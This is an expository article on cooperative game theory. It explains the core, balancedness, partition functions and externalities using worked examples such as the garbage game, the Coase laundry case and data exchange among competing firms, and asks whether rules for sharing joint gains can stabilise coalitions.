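# Externalities and the core: whether rules for sharing joint gains can stabilise coalitions that hurt outsiders

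## Coalitions, the core and effects on outsiders

Cooperative game theory is the study of players who can make binding agreements, and of which agreements will hold when any group of players can leave and make its own arrangements. Suppose three firms, A, B and C, sell to the same customers. Any two can cooperate, for instance by pooling data to improve their products, and take customers from the third. All three can also cooperate. Is there an agreement among the three that no firm or pair would rather abandon? If not, can the firms create one by settling in advance on a sharing rule, which is a rule for dividing their joint gains?

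This form of the question is recent. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025) studied participants who trade data but do not compete. It suggested that stability would usually fail once two collaborators could take customers from everyone else, and raised the question of whether structured rules for splitting the gains might restore it. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) has since examined one such rule among competing firms. Both papers rely on much older concepts, most of which date from a time when theorists preferred to leave out effects on outsiders.

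### Worth, side payments and the core

A coalition is a group of players who coordinate their actions by binding agreement. The grand coalition contains everyone, and an outsider is any player outside the coalition under discussion. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff its members can obtain together. A side payment is a transfer of money or other value between players as part of an agreement. If players can make side payments freely, and a unit of money is worth the same to each of them, a single number is enough to describe what each coalition can achieve, because its members can divide the total however they like.

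A coalition blocks an outcome if its members can all do strictly better by leaving together. Suppose the three firms jointly earn 105 and take 35 each. If A and B could earn 76 together by leaving, they could take 38 each, so they block the equal split. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can block, and an outcome in it is core-stable. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of "final settlements" in 1881. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) credits Donald Gillies with the first explicit definition.

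With side payments the core comes down to a list of inequalities, which Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, set out for any number of players. Call the set of all players N. The payoffs must add up to v(N), and the members of every coalition S must together receive at least v(S). For three firms with payoffs *a*, *b* and *c*, this means:

- *a* + *b* + *c* = v(ABC)
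- *a* ≥ v(A), *b* ≥ v(B), *c* ≥ v(C)
- *a* + *b* ≥ v(AB), *a* + *c* ≥ v(AC), *b* + *c* ≥ v(BC)

If the members of S receive less than v(S) in total, they can leave, collect v(S), and share the difference so that each gains. If they receive v(S) or more, no division of v(S) makes all of them better off.

### When the inequalities have no solution

Payoffs that satisfy all of these inequalities may not exist. Suppose each firm is worth 20 alone and each pair is worth 76, and consider two values for the grand coalition.

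Suppose first that the three firms together earn 120. An equal split gives each firm 40, so each pair receives 80, which is more than the 76 it could earn by leaving. This split is in the core, as is every other division of the 120 that gives no firm more than 44, since that leaves at least 76 for the other two.

If the total falls to 105, the most each firm can receive falls to 105 − 76 = 29. Three firms at 29 use up only 87, and no firm can receive any of the remaining 18 without giving the other two a reason to leave. The core is therefore empty, even though the three firms together still produce more than a pair and a lone firm do (76 + 20 = 96).

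If the firms try anyway, starting from 35 each, A and B leave and take 38 each, while C drops to 20. C can then offer A 45 and keep 31, which both prefer to what they have. This leaves B with 20, so B offers C 40 and keeps 36. The offers can continue indefinitely.

Adding the three inequalities for pairs gives a condition on v(N). Each firm belongs to two pairs, so the left-hand sides sum to 2(*a* + *b* + *c*), which equals 2v(N). The right-hand sides sum to v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC). If this sum exceeds 2v(N), no payoffs can satisfy all three inequalities and the core is empty. In the example the pairs' worths sum to 228, which is less than 2v(N) when v(N) is 120 but more when v(N) is 105. The core can be non-empty only if the grand coalition earns at least 114.

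The general version of this test is balancedness. Each coalition gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights of the coalitions containing any given player must add up to 1. The game is balanced if, for every such choice of weights, the weighted sum of the coalitions' worths is at most v(N). Serrano suggests reading the weights as shares of a day that each player divides among several coalitions. The grand coalition must then earn at least as much as the players could from any such schedule. Giving each of the three pairs a weight of one half produces the test above.

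Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, independently proved that, with side payments, the core is non-empty exactly when the game is balanced. The adding-up argument proves one direction. The other follows from linear programming, the theory of optimising a sum under linear constraints. The core is non-empty if the smallest total payment that would satisfy every coalition at once is no larger than v(N). By the duality theorem of linear programming, that payment equals the largest weighted sum of worths that any admissible weights can produce, so the core is non-empty exactly when no admissible weights produce a sum greater than v(N).

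For three players the condition reduces to five inequalities, and Dehez and Pacini point out that only the one about pairs matters if the game is superadditive, meaning that two separate coalitions never lose in total by merging. In their numerical example the players are worth 25, 15 and 20 alone, and the pairs are worth 40 (first and second), 69 (first and third) and 66 (second and third). The pairs sum to 175, so a grand coalition worth 90 would pass the test for pairs, which requires at least half that sum. But the game would not be superadditive, because the second and third players can secure 66 while the first secures 25, a total of 91, and the core would be empty. If the grand coalition is worth 97, the core includes payoffs of 31, 24.5 and 41.5, which give the second and third players together exactly the 66 they could secure as a pair.

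A more extreme case is the standard example of an empty core, the three-player majority game, in which any two players can take the entire prize of 1 and a player alone gets nothing. To satisfy all three pairs, a division would have to give each pair at least 1, for a total of 3. Each player belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to only twice the prize, or 2. Some pair therefore receives less than 1 and can do better by taking the whole prize.

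### When payoffs cannot be redivided

All of this assumes side payments, but competitors may well be able to pool data and yet be unable or unwilling to transfer profits to each other. For such cases, Aumann replaced the single number v(S) with a set of payoff lists, each giving one payoff per member. A coalition then blocks an outcome only if some list in its set gives every member strictly more than that outcome does.

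Ruling out side payments can make an unstable agreement stable. In the earlier example, three firms earn 105 together and split it equally, so each gets 35. Suppose that any pair would earn 76 on its own, in fixed and unequal shares. If A and B cooperated, A would earn 46 and B would earn 30. B and C would also earn 46 and 30, as would C and A. Each pair would earn more in total than the 70 it receives in the grand coalition, but one of its firms would drop from 35 to 30 and the other could not compensate it. So no pair leaves, and the equal split is core-stable.

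Ruling out side payments can also make a coalition unstable. Suppose the grand coalition earns 120, with 60 going to A and 30 each to B and C, but B and C can earn 38 each as a pair. Without side payments, B and C leave. If A could pay each of them 10, all three would have 40 and nobody would leave. Whether players can make side payments therefore affects stability, but the direction of the effect depends on how the payoffs are distributed.

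Without side payments, balancedness requires that the grand coalition be able to give every player their payoff from any time-sharing schedule. *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) gives a new proof of Herbert Scarf's theorem that every balanced game of this kind has a non-empty core. The converse is false, so an unbalanced game may still have a stable outcome, as the uneven pairs do.

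*Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) gives a three-player example in which the players rank the possible groupings and transfer no money. When players 1 and 3 are together, 2 and 3 prefer to pair up. From there 1 and 2 prefer to pair up, and then 1 and 3 do, which leads back to the start. No grouping is stable. The players care about the whole grouping, including which other players have joined together, and neither v(S) nor Aumann's sets can represent that.

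### The partition function

The examples so far gave a lone firm a worth of 20. But a lone firm's position depends on whether its two rivals have pooled their data. Suppose C earns 30 if A and B stay separate and 20 if they pool. Then C's worth has no single value, and writing v(C) = 20 assumes that A and B have joined forces. Serrano states that the standard formulation assumes outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from achieving the payoffs ascribed to it, but outsiders usually can in a market where firms take customers from each other.

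*N-person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) makes a coalition's worth depend on how everyone else is grouped. A partition divides all the players into coalitions, with a player alone counting as a coalition of one. The partition function is in effect a table that gives a worth V(S, π) for each coalition S in each partition π that contains it.

The table below shows two partition functions for three identical firms. The first uses invented numbers for the data-pooling firms. The second comes from *Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013). In that example, the firms make the same good at a cost of 2 per unit and choose how much to produce, and the price is 14 minus total output.

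| Grouping | Firms that pool data | Firms that choose output |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 30 each | 9 each |
| One pair, one outsider | pair 76, outsider 20 | pair 16, outsider 16 |
| All three together | 105 | 36 |

An externality is the effect of a coalition's formation on outsiders. In the first column, C's worth falls from 30 to 20 when A and B join, so the externality is negative. In the second column, C's worth rises from 9 to 16, so the externality is positive. The two firms that join cut production to raise the price, and C benefits from the higher price without cutting its own production. The pair earns 16, less than the 18 its members earned separately. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, give the general definition. A game has positive externalities if a coalition's worth always rises when two other coalitions merge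 and the rest of the partition stays the same, and negative externalities if it always falls. Some games fit neither description.

Ray and Vohra describe the usual way to construct such a table. It starts with an ordinary game in which players choose actions. Each coalition coordinates its own members' actions, and the coalitions compete until none wants to change course. The payoffs at that point become the table's entries. Each entry therefore already includes a prediction of how outsiders behave once they have grouped themselves, but not of how they will group. The format also represents every externality as an effect of how players are grouped, which leaves no place for an outsider who does something deliberately harmful.

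### What a departing coalition expects

With a partition function, the definition of the core is no longer complete. When the three output-setting firms cooperate, each receives 12. A firm that leaves will earn 16 if the other two stay together but only 9 if they separate. Leaving is therefore profitable only if the other two stay together, and the table does not determine whether they will. To define blocking, theorists have to add a response assumption, which states what a departing coalition expects the remaining players to do. They have proposed several, which differ mainly in whether the remaining players stay together or separate.

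Under the worst-case response assumption, a departing coalition expects the response that hurts it most. The value v(S) in the ordinary core inequalities is therefore the smallest V(S, π) listed for S in the partition function table. For the output-setting firms, a firm alone is worth 9 and a pair is worth 16, so 12 each is core-stable. If each firm had instead expected the other two to stay together, each would have demanded 16, for a total of 48 when only 36 was available, and the core would have been empty.

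Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note that the worst grouping of outsiders for a departing coalition depends on the sign of the externality. The coalition fears that the outsiders will each act alone if the externality is positive, and that they will unite if it is negative. Tang and colleagues' definition for competing firms is of the second kind, since firms that leave expect all the others to share all their data with each other.

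For the three data-pooling firms, the assumption about how outsiders group makes no difference to the core. A pair that leaves faces a single outsider, who has nobody to join, so the pair is worth 76 under any assumption. A lone firm is worth either 20 or 30, depending on how the other two group. If the grand coalition earns 120, every division in the core already gives each firm at least 32, which is more than a lone firm's worth in either case. If it earns 105, the pairs' worth alone is enough to make the core empty. This changes with four firms, because a departing pair leaves two outsiders who may or may not pool their data.

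The worst-case approach goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 calculated a coalition's worth by assuming that the other players would take the most damaging actions available. They had mainly zero-sum games in mind, where outsiders gain whatever the coalition loses and so benefit from harming it. Ray and Vohra object to using the approach in other settings. In the output example, a cartel would have to assume that its rivals will flood the market and drive profits to zero, at great cost to themselves. The version based on the partition function is milder. It assumes that outsiders group themselves in the way that most damages the coalition but then act in their own interest, so the lone firm expects 9 rather than 0. The outsiders may still have no reason to choose that grouping.

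Tang and colleagues observe, in favour of assuming the worst case, that a coalition which leaves on that assumption will never do worse than it expected. The assumption also makes leaving look as unattractive as possible, so fewer coalitions block and the core is as large as any response assumption can make it. If the core is empty under worst-case expectations, it is therefore empty under all the others. A core-stable outcome under worst-case expectations is weaker evidence of stability, because a coalition that expects outsiders to respond less harshly may still leave.

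## The case that harm to outsiders leaves no stable agreement

The strongest evidence against stability comes from games in which some coalition would leave even if it expected the other players to respond in the way most harmful to it. Contests over a fixed total are the simplest examples.

### Competing for a fixed total

Suppose firms A, B and C serve a market of 90 customers, each worth 1 in profit. Better data help a firm win customers from its rivals but bring no new customers into the market. If no firms pool their data, each serves 30 customers. If two pool, they take 10 customers from the third, so the pair serves 70 and the outsider 20. If all three pool, no firm has an advantage, and the total is still 90.

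The pair's 70 and the outsider's 20 add up to the 90 that all three earn together. Game theorists call a game constant-sum if this is true of every coalition S and the coalition of everyone else, written N∖S:

v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N)

With side payments, a constant-sum game has an empty core whenever cooperation gains anything. If a division of v(N) is in the core, the members of any coalition S must together receive at least v(S), and the other players must together receive at least v(N∖S). In a constant-sum game these two amounts add up to v(N), so each side receives exactly its worth. This also applies to coalitions of one, so each player receives exactly what they are worth alone. The worth of S must therefore equal the sum of its members' individual worths, which means that no coalition gains from cooperating.

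The market of 90 fails this test. A lone firm that expects its rivals to pool is worth 20 and a pair is worth 70, so a core outcome would have to pay each firm exactly 20. That would leave 30 of the 90 undistributed and give each pair only 40. The three-player majority game has the same problem in a more extreme form, because a pair takes everything. The problem cannot arise with only two players, because the constant-sum condition makes their worths additive.

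The condition follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's worst-case definition of worth, which *Sewage Discharging in a Line* (2023) adopts for a game about pollution. If all players' payoffs always add up to the same total, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that what a coalition S can guarantee itself and what the other players can guarantee themselves add up to that total. The same is true of the partition function for a fixed market with negative externalities, because in the worst case for S all the others unite and the two coalitions divide the whole market. The others have good reason to unite, as they do in a zero-sum game.

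Few markets are fixed in this strict sense. Pooled data may improve a product enough to attract new customers, or change the profit on each sale. In the example, however, if each pair is still worth 70, the three firms must earn at least 105 together for any division to satisfy all the pairs, so full pooling would have to enlarge the market by at least a sixth.

### The garbage game

Shapley and Shubik (1969), in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*, gave the best-known example of an economy that harm to others makes unstable. Each of *n* players has a bag of garbage and must dump it in somebody's yard. Each bag costs the owner of the yard 1. The members of a coalition dump all their bags on outsiders, but cannot prevent the outsiders from dumping on them. If |S| is the number of members, a coalition S that leaves anyone out therefore ends up with the outsiders' *n* − |S|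 bags:

v(S) = −(*n* − |S|)

The grand coalition has no outsiders to dump on, so it must keep every bag, and v(N) = −*n*.

Consider the coalitions that leave out just one player. There are *n* of them, and each is worth −1, because it receives a single bag. Each player belongs to *n* − 1 of these coalitions. Adding up their core inequalities therefore counts everyone's payoff *n* − 1 times, and since all the payoffs together come to −*n*, the result is:

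(*n* − 1) × (−*n*) ≥ −*n*

Dividing by −*n* reverses the inequality and leaves *n* − 1 ≤ 1. This is false with more than two players, so the core is empty. If ten neighbours agree to keep one bag each, nine of them can break the agreement and dump their bags on the tenth, which leaves the nine with one bag between them instead of nine.

The constant-sum theorem gives the same result. S receives *n* − |S| bags and the others receive |S|, so cooperation changes who receives the garbage but the total is always *n*.

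This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can keep other people's garbage out. Nakayama's *Garbage Gameと排除費用について*, a Japanese article on the garbage game and the cost of exclusion, relaxes that assumption with Tokyo's "garbage war" in mind. Most of the city's waste was flowing into one ward, Koto, which rebelled, and the governor proposed that each ward dispose of its own. In Nakayama's second game, a coalition can pay to shut out outsiders' garbage, and outsiders likewise shut out the coalition's. A coalition that leaves must therefore dispose of its own garbage and also pay for the barrier. It would do better to stay in an agreement under which everyone disposes of their own, so that agreement is in the core. A firm losing customers to a better product usually can't pay to block the harm in this way.

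Nakayama also worked out a compromise for the version without barriers, choosing the payoffs that minimise the largest shortfall of any coalition. If three players have 1, 2 and 3 bags, the compromise gives them losses of 3, 2 and 1. The player with the most garbage loses the least, because a coalition gains most by including that player.

The empty core also depends on side payments. Abe's *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads* examines a version without them, in which players choose whose yard to dump in. If three players have agreed to keep their own bags, A and B could leave the agreement and dump theirs on C, but C could then dump its bag on one of them. That player would still have one bag and so would gain nothing by leaving. Both would gain if the other could pay half the cost of that bag, but without side payments the pair has no reason to leave under worst-case expectations.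 Many other outcomes are stable by the same test, including one in which everybody else dumps on the player with the least garbage. Abe notes that the core is empty again if outsiders are assumed to respond in their own interests, either separately or as a group.

### Two factories and a laundry

Harm to others can change the total. Aivazian and Callen (1981), in *The Coase theorem and the empty core*, constructed an example in which cooperation produces a gain but the players cannot settle on how to share it. They were challenging the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. According to the theorem, if bargaining costs nothing, the people affected by a harm such as pollution will agree on an efficient outcome whichever side has the legal right.

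Factories A and B produce smoke that raises the costs of a laundry, C. The factories are not legally liable for the damage, so C has to pay them if it wants them to stop. The profits per period are:

| Who cooperates | Profit of the coalition | Profit of those outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | A 3,000, B 8,000, C 24,000 | 35,000 |
| A and B | 15,000 | C 24,000 | 39,000 |
| A and C | 31,000 | B 8,000 | 39,000 |
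| B and C | 36,000 | A 3,000 | 39,000 |
| All three | 40,000 | none | 40,000 |

The best outcome is for both factories to close and for the laundry to share its 40,000 with them. But A can receive at most 4,000 of it, because B and C can earn 36,000 without A. Similarly, B can receive at most 9,000 and C at most 25,000. These limits add up to 38,000, so paying out the remaining 2,000 would give some pair a reason to leave. The game also fails the balancedness test, since the pairs' profits add up to 82,000 and half of that, 41,000, is more than 40,000.

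In the example, each pair of firms earns 4,000 more together than separately, and all three together earn 5,000 more. The third firm therefore adds only 1,000 to any pair's gain. A division could satisfy every pair only if the joint gain were at least 6,000.

If the factories are liable for the smoke, a stable agreement exists. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009) point out in *The empty core in the Coase theorem* that the factories would owe the laundry 16,000 if they operated, since it makes 40,000 when they are closed and 24,000 when they are open. Together they can earn at most 15,000, so they close. The laundry keeps its 40,000, and nobody can do better by leaving the agreement. The outcome therefore depends on the legal rule, contrary to the Coase theorem.

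### Coase's reply

Coase (1981), in a comment also titled *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, accepted Aivazian and Callen's arithmetic but not their conclusion. They had started by dividing the 40,000 into 4,750 for A, 9,750 for B and 25,500 for C. B and C together receive 35,250 under this division, but they can earn 36,000 as a pair. A can then make C a better offer, and so on without end.

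Coase followed this process through six rounds, letting each new pair split its gain equally. The deals kept changing, but the firms' average profits settled at about 4,333 for A, 9,333 for B and 25,333 for C. All three firms would do better under the original division of the 40,000. Assuming a different order of deals would change the averages but not their total of 39,000, so the laundry could always offer both factories something better. Coase argued that firms able to foresee this outcome would prefer a joint agreement to endless renegotiation.

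The firms therefore have good reason to want a lasting agreement, but that does not make any particular agreement stable. B and C would still gain from pairing up today, even if they would regret it later. A firm that foresaw the later losses might hold back, but Coase chose not to insist on that argument.

Coase put more weight on contracts. The renegotiation requires agreements that anyone can abandon at will, whereas real contracts run for a fixed period and include penalties for breaking them. Coase proposed that a factory that reopened should pay the laundry 10,000 per period, and that if the laundry made a deal with one factory and excluded the other, it should pay the excluded factory 20,000 per period. These penalties are more than large enough to deter defection. If B and C left, they would earn 36,000 and owe A 20,000, leaving them 16,000 instead of 35,250. If A and B left, they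 would owe more than they earned.

Penalties make it expensive for a pair to leave, so they protect an agreement once the firms have signed it, but they do not determine which agreement the firms sign. B and C could begin by signing an equally binding contract with each other that guarantees their 36,000. They could then invite A to join and share the extra 1,000, which would leave A with between 3,000 and 4,000. The firms would still reach the efficient total of 40,000, but the division would depend on who had signed first, and A would have preferred to sign first with B or C.

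### The later debate

Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, objected to the logic of the example. On Vind's reading, the Coase theorem states that any equilibrium of costless bargaining is efficient. If there is no equilibrium, the theorem is still true, but only because it applies to nothing. This argument saves the theorem but leaves the firms with no agreement they would all keep, which is what matters for stability. Vind added that an equilibrium could generally exist only if a rule stopped small coalitions from doing what was best for them unless everyone affected also gained. Vind thought such a rule unrealistic and very hard to enforce by law.

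In 2003 Aivazian and Callen showed that realistic bargaining costs can make the problem worse. Many readers had thought such costs would make it go away, because Coase ended the comment by dismissing the close study of a world in which bargaining is free. Aivazian and Callen's argument, which Guzzini and Palestrini set out in detail, includes the costs of two-party and three-party agreements in the condition on pairs. The core becomes harder to achieve if the three-party agreement costs more than one and a half times as much as the two-party agreement, and easier if it costs less. If each participant adds the same amount, the ratio is exactly one and a half and the costs don't affect the condition.

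Aivazian and Callen assumed that bargaining costs rise more than proportionally with the number of participants. If every agreement instead cost a flat 2,000, regardless of how many firms signed it, a pair in their example would gain 2,000 and all three firms together would gain 3,000. An equal split would give each firm 1,000, no pair could do better on its own, and the core would no longer be empty. Bargaining costs can therefore leave the core empty or make a stable agreement possible, depending on how quickly they rise with the number of firms.

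Guzzini and Palestrini considered a different deterrent, loss of reputation. A firm that breaks an agreement looks unreliable and may find it harder to persuade its next partner. If this loss grows with every broken agreement and is large enough, the three-party agreement becomes stable, and any pair that forms will go on to include the third firm. They add that the firms may never reach a first agreement. Loss of reputation, like a penalty clause, discourages firms from leaving but doesn't help them choose how to divide the gains.

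### Value taken and value created

In the fixed market, the garbage game and the laundry, a coalition that leaves somebody out is worth too much compared with the grand coalition. The examples differ in where that worth comes from, as a simple calculation for three players shows.

Start from the position in which everybody acts separately. Suppose that any pair, by cooperating, creates new value *e* and also takes *t* from the outsider. Its members are then better off by *e* + *t* in total. Suppose that all three together create new value *E*. Taking from outsiders adds nothing to *E*, because the grand coalition has no outsiders. Adding up the inequalities for the three pairs gives 2*E* ≥ 3(*e* + *t*), so a core-stable outcome requires:

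*E* ≥ 1.5 × (*e* + *t*)

If *E* is at least this large, splitting it equally satisfies every pair. The table applies this condition to the examples, including the data-pooling firms of the previous section, which earned either 105 or 120 together.

| Example | Pair creates (*e*) | Pair takes (*t*) | All three create (*E*) | *E* needed for a core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market of 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
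| Garbage game | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Factories and laundry | 4,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Data pooling, total 105 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 24 |
| Data pooling, total 120 | 6 | 10 | 30 | 24 |

In the fixed market and the garbage game, cooperation creates nothing, so taking any amount from the outsider is enough to empty the core. The instability also wastes nothing, because the firms still have 90 customers between them, and the neighbours the same number of bags, whichever coalition forms. In the laundry's case, by contrast, the firms lose 1,000 per period if they stop at a pair and 5,000 if they never cooperate.

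The laundry example also gives weak support to the view that harm to outsiders destroys stability. The smoke harms the laundry before any coalition forms, but forming a pair creates no externality here, because it leaves the outsider's profit unchanged. When A and B join forces, for example, C still earns 24,000. The core is empty because two firms can capture four fifths of the gain without the third.

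The data-pooling firms show that taking from outsiders can prevent a stable agreement even when cooperation is productive. If pairs took no customers from the third firm, the three firms would need to create at least 9 in new value together to have a stable agreement. Because each pair takes 10 from the third firm, they need to create at least 24. The taking therefore prevents a stable agreement if the three create 15, but not if they create 30.

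## Firms that share data while competing for customers

The earlier examples used invented payoffs for the data-pooling firms. Several recent models derive payoffs from the data each firm receives, but their results on stability conflict. The results differ mostly because the models differ on whether two firms can make an unequal deal, in which one gives much more data than it gets.

### Sharing without competition

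A firm that shares its data still has the data afterwards, so stability is easy to achieve if sharing costs nothing and the firms don't compete. Under full exchange, in which every firm shares all its data with every other firm, each firm has all the data, and no group can do better by leaving. Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies*, therefore looked for exchanges that are core-stable without payments and in which each participant also benefits in proportion to what it contributes.

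Jiaxin Song and colleagues added a cost of sharing in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*. A firm's payoff in their model is the value of the data it receives minus the cost of the data it gives away. Once sharing is costly, even three firms may have no stable exchange. In one example, a firm benefits only if it receives nearly all of a partner's data, and sharing with two partners is prohibitively expensive. The possible partnerships have these net payoffs:

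- A and B: 0.25 for A and 0.125 for B
- B and C: 0.25 for B and 0.125 for C
- C and A: 0.25 for C and 0.125 for A

B would leave A for C, C would then leave B for A, and A would leave C for B. The firms could also pass data round in a circle, but one of them would make a loss and drop out.

Song and colleagues proved that a core-stable exchange always exists if benefits are concave and costs are convex. Concave benefits mean that each additional batch of data is worth no more than the one before, and convex costs mean that each additional batch costs at least as much to share. The proof works by showing that the game is balanced. If A could reach the same payoff by working with either B or C, it could exchange half as much data with both at once instead of dividing its time between them. Because benefits are concave and costs are convex, a firm's payoff from a blend of two exchanges is at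 least the average of its payoffs from the two, so A is no worse off. Applying this to every firm gives an exchange among all of them that matches any time-sharing schedule.

This argument fails when firms compete, because each firm's payoff also depends on how much data its rivals have. If any two of three firms could take the whole market and split it equally, each firm could get half the market in either of its two possible pairs. Balancedness would then require an exchange among all three that gives each of them half the market at once, which is impossible. Song and colleagues suspected this problem when they raised the question of sharing rules.

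Ronen Gradwohl and Moshe Tennenholtz had made a similar distinction in *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (2020). They observed that full sharing is optimal for firms in unrelated markets, but that a firm can lose when its competitors' predictions improve, so whether sharing is worthwhile depends on the details of the market.

### How data turn into market share

Tang and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the model without competition, modelled such a market. In it, *n* firms serve the same customers and use data to make predictions, for instance about demand. A table describes the exchange, and its entry *x*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of firm *j*'s data that firm *i* receives. Row *i* lists everything firm *i* gets and determines the accuracy of its predictions, *P*ᵢ. More data never reduce a firm's accuracy. A firm's market share rises with its own accuracy and falls with its rivals'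 accuracy.

Sharing costs nothing in this model, and market shares always add up to 1. As in the fixed market of 90 customers, better predictions move customers between firms but don't bring in new ones. If the firms could make side payments, the constant-sum theorem would therefore rule out a core whenever firms could gain by cooperating. Tang and colleagues do not allow side payments, so a stable exchange is still possible.

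A coalition that leaves can exchange data only among its own members, and it expects the worst case, in which the outsiders share all their data with each other. It blocks the current exchange if every member would still gain market share.

### When every customer chooses the most accurate firm

Tang and colleagues first consider customers who always choose the firm with the highest accuracy. Firms that tie for first place split the market equally, and the others get nothing.

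Suppose each of three identical firms has accuracy equal to the amount of data it receives from the others. If all three exchange data, they tie and each serves a third of the market. Two of the firms, A and B, can do better by exchanging data only with each other, since each then serves half.

C would now like to win over A or B. But A already has half the market and can get more only by being the single most accurate firm. C has no reason to help A do that, because C would still have no customers. The exchange between A and B is therefore core-stable.

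Tang and colleagues proved that a core-stable exchange exists in every market of this kind. The firms can differ in their prediction methods and computing resources, as long as accuracy changes continuously with the data received. The proof constructs the stable coalition in three steps:

1. List the candidates. Every member of a blocking coalition must end up with some customers, so all its members must tie for the highest accuracy. A candidate is a coalition whose members can reach a common accuracy that the outsiders cannot exceed by sharing everything with each other. To keep the tie, some members may have to accept less data than the others could give them.
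2. For each candidate, find the highest accuracy that its members can reach together, and the market share each of them would then have.
3. Choose the candidate that gives its members the largest market share each. If several do equally well, choose the largest of them.

Call the chosen coalition S\*. Its members exchange data as in step 2, and the remaining firms share everything among themselves. Suppose some other coalition S could block this outcome. If S includes a member of S\*, that firm must get a larger market share in S than in S\*. This is impossible, because no candidate offers its members more than S\* does.

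If S and S\* have no members in common, the members of each are outsiders to the other. Outsiders cannot exceed a candidate's accuracy, so the two coalitions must be equally accurate. They could then combine, with each continuing its own internal exchange, and every member would be at least as accurate as before. No other firm would rise into first place, because the firms outside the combined coalition would have fewer partners. The combined coalition would give its members at least as large a market share as S\* did and would have more members, so step 3 would have selected it instead of S\*.

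If the firms are identical and each firm's accuracy equals the amount of data it receives, this procedure selects a bare majority. A smaller coalition would lose to the outsiders or tie with them, and a larger one would divide the market among more members than necessary. With 12 firms, seven share the market and five have no customers.

The result holds only if members cannot redivide what they win. In the three-firm example, C could win A over if the two could take the market and transfer profits so that A kept 60% and C kept 40%.

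### When customers respond gradually

Real customers also care about brands and habits, so a slightly less accurate firm does not usually lose all its customers. Tang and colleagues model this by giving each firm a weight *g*(*P*ᵢ) that rises continuously with its accuracy. A firm's market share is its weight divided by the sum of all firms' weights. They assume that *g*(0) = 0 and that a firm's own data do not count towards its accuracy, so a firm that receives no data gets no customers as long as some other firm receives any.

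In an example with the same three identical firms and weights equal to accuracy, A and B each start with half the market and C has none. C gives A all its data and asks for a quarter of A's in return. A then has a weight of 1, C has a weight of 0.25, and B has no weight because nobody shares with it. A's market share rises from 50% to 80%, and C's from zero to 20%.

B can respond by offering C all its data in return for half of C's. This gives C two thirds of the market and B one third. A is left with nothing and can start making offers of its own.

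Any pair that leaves takes the whole market, because the third firm has no data from others. The pair can divide the market in any proportion by varying how much data each member gives the other. In effect, an unequal exchange of data replaces a side payment.

In any outcome at least one firm has customers, so the other two together have less than the whole market. Those two can leave, take the whole market, and divide it so that both gain. The core is therefore empty, as in the three-player majority game. This holds for any weight function that meets the assumptions, including *g*(*x*) = *x*ʳ for any positive *r*.

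A large *r* means that customers nearly always choose the most accurate firm. Even then, a pair can divide the market unevenly, because a small difference in accuracy produces a large difference in market share. Stability returns only in the extreme case, where the slightest difference in accuracy gives one firm the whole market. The core that exists in that case is little reason to expect one in markets that only come close to it.

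### How far from stable?

Since no exchange is exactly stable, Tang and colleagues calculated how close to stable an exchange can be. They call an exchange β-core-stable if no coalition can leave and multiply every member's market share by more than β. The ordinary core corresponds to β = 1.

Under full exchange each firm has a market share of 1/*n*. Suppose that *k* firms leave and share everything with each other. Each of them receives data from *k* − 1 others and has a weight of *g*(*k* − 1), while each of the *n* − *k* outsiders has a weight of *g*(*n* − *k* − 1). Dividing a member's new market share by its old one gives the factor by which it grows:

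*n* × *g*(*k* − 1) / [*k* × *g*(*k* − 1) + (*n* − *k*) × *g*(*n* − *k* − 1)]

When *k* = *n*, no firm is outside the coalition and the factor is 1. The factor's largest value over all coalition sizes is the smallest β that works for full exchange. Tang and colleagues proved that no other exchange works with a smaller β. An uneven exchange leaves some firms with less than 1/*n* of the market, and the firms with the smallest shares can gain at least as much by leaving together.

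With three firms and *k* = 2, the formula gives 3*g*(1) / [2*g*(1) + *g*(0)]. Since *g*(0) = 0, this equals 3/2 for any weight function. The two firms with the smallest market shares together hold at most two thirds of the market. If they leave, they hold all of it and can divide it so that each firm's share grows by at least half. Under full exchange, each share grows by exactly half, from 1/3 to 1/2.

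Let *t* be the fraction of firms that leave. With many firms and linear weights, the formula approaches *t* / [*t*² + (1 − *t*)²]. This is largest at *t* = 1/√2, or about 71% of the firms, where the factor is (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207. With quadratic weights (*g*(*x*) = *x*²), the limit is 4/3. The table also applies the formula to smaller markets.

| Number of firms | Factor, linear weights | Coalition that gains most | Factor, quadratic weights | Coalition that gains most |
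|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 2 firms | 1.50 | 2 firms |
| 4 | 1.33 | 3 firms | 1.33 | 3 firms |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3 or 4 firms | 1.43 | 3 firms |
| 12 | 1.24 | 8 firms | 1.37 | 8 firms |
| Very many | 1.21 | 71% of firms | 1.33 | 67% of firms |

These factors suggest that full exchange could survive if leaving were moderately expensive. With 12 firms and linear weights, for example, no firms would leave if leaving cost each of them a fifth of its new revenue. Full exchange is harder to protect when customers are more sensitive to accuracy. For weights of the form *x*ʳ, the limit for very many firms rises towards 2 as *r* increases.

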